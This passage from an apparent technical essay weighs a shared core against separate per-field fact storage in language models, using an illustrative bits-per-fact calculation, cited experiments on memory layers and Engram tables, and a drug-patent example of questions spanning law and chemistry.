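Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model can hold 10 billion bits. General language and reasoning take 4 billion, and the other 6 billion are split evenly between law and chemistry. If each field has 300 million facts, each fact gets 10 bits. If we split the model into two independent halves, one for each field, each half has 5 billion bits but still needs 4 billion for language and reasoning. That leaves 1 billion for facts, or about 3.3 bits per fact, and the share of falsehoods accepted rises from about 0.1% to about 10%. Keeping a shared core and storing only the facts separately avoids most of this loss, which may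 be why the designs that researchers have tested keep a shared core.

Experiments confirm that the common part can become too small. Berges and colleagues found that replacing three feed-forward layers with memory layers worked better than replacing one, but replacing six worked no better than replacing one. The average penalty per token was 2.06 with the best arrangement of three and 2.11 with six. Cheng and colleagues varied the share of their models' spare capacity that went to the Engram table and found that 20% to 25% worked best. At about 60%, the models did no better than a pure mixture of experts, and beyond that they did worse. These declines came from giving storage too much space at the expense of computation, so they don't measure how much separating law from chemistry would hurt performance.

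Learning also transfers between facts. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, attention patterns that a model learned from facts about a small group of people helped it learn facts about everyone else. A new field could benefit from an older one in the same way if both use the same attention layers. Strictly separating the fields would prevent this transfer as well as the interference.

Many questions need more than one field. For example, whether a patent on a drug covers a slightly altered version of the molecule depends on both chemistry and patent law. Li allows "bridges" between fields and suggests using the similarity of the fields' vectors to find candidates, but his system works out each field's answer independently. For the patent question, it might return a chemical description and a legal rule, each correctly labeled, and leave the user to apply the rule to the molecule.
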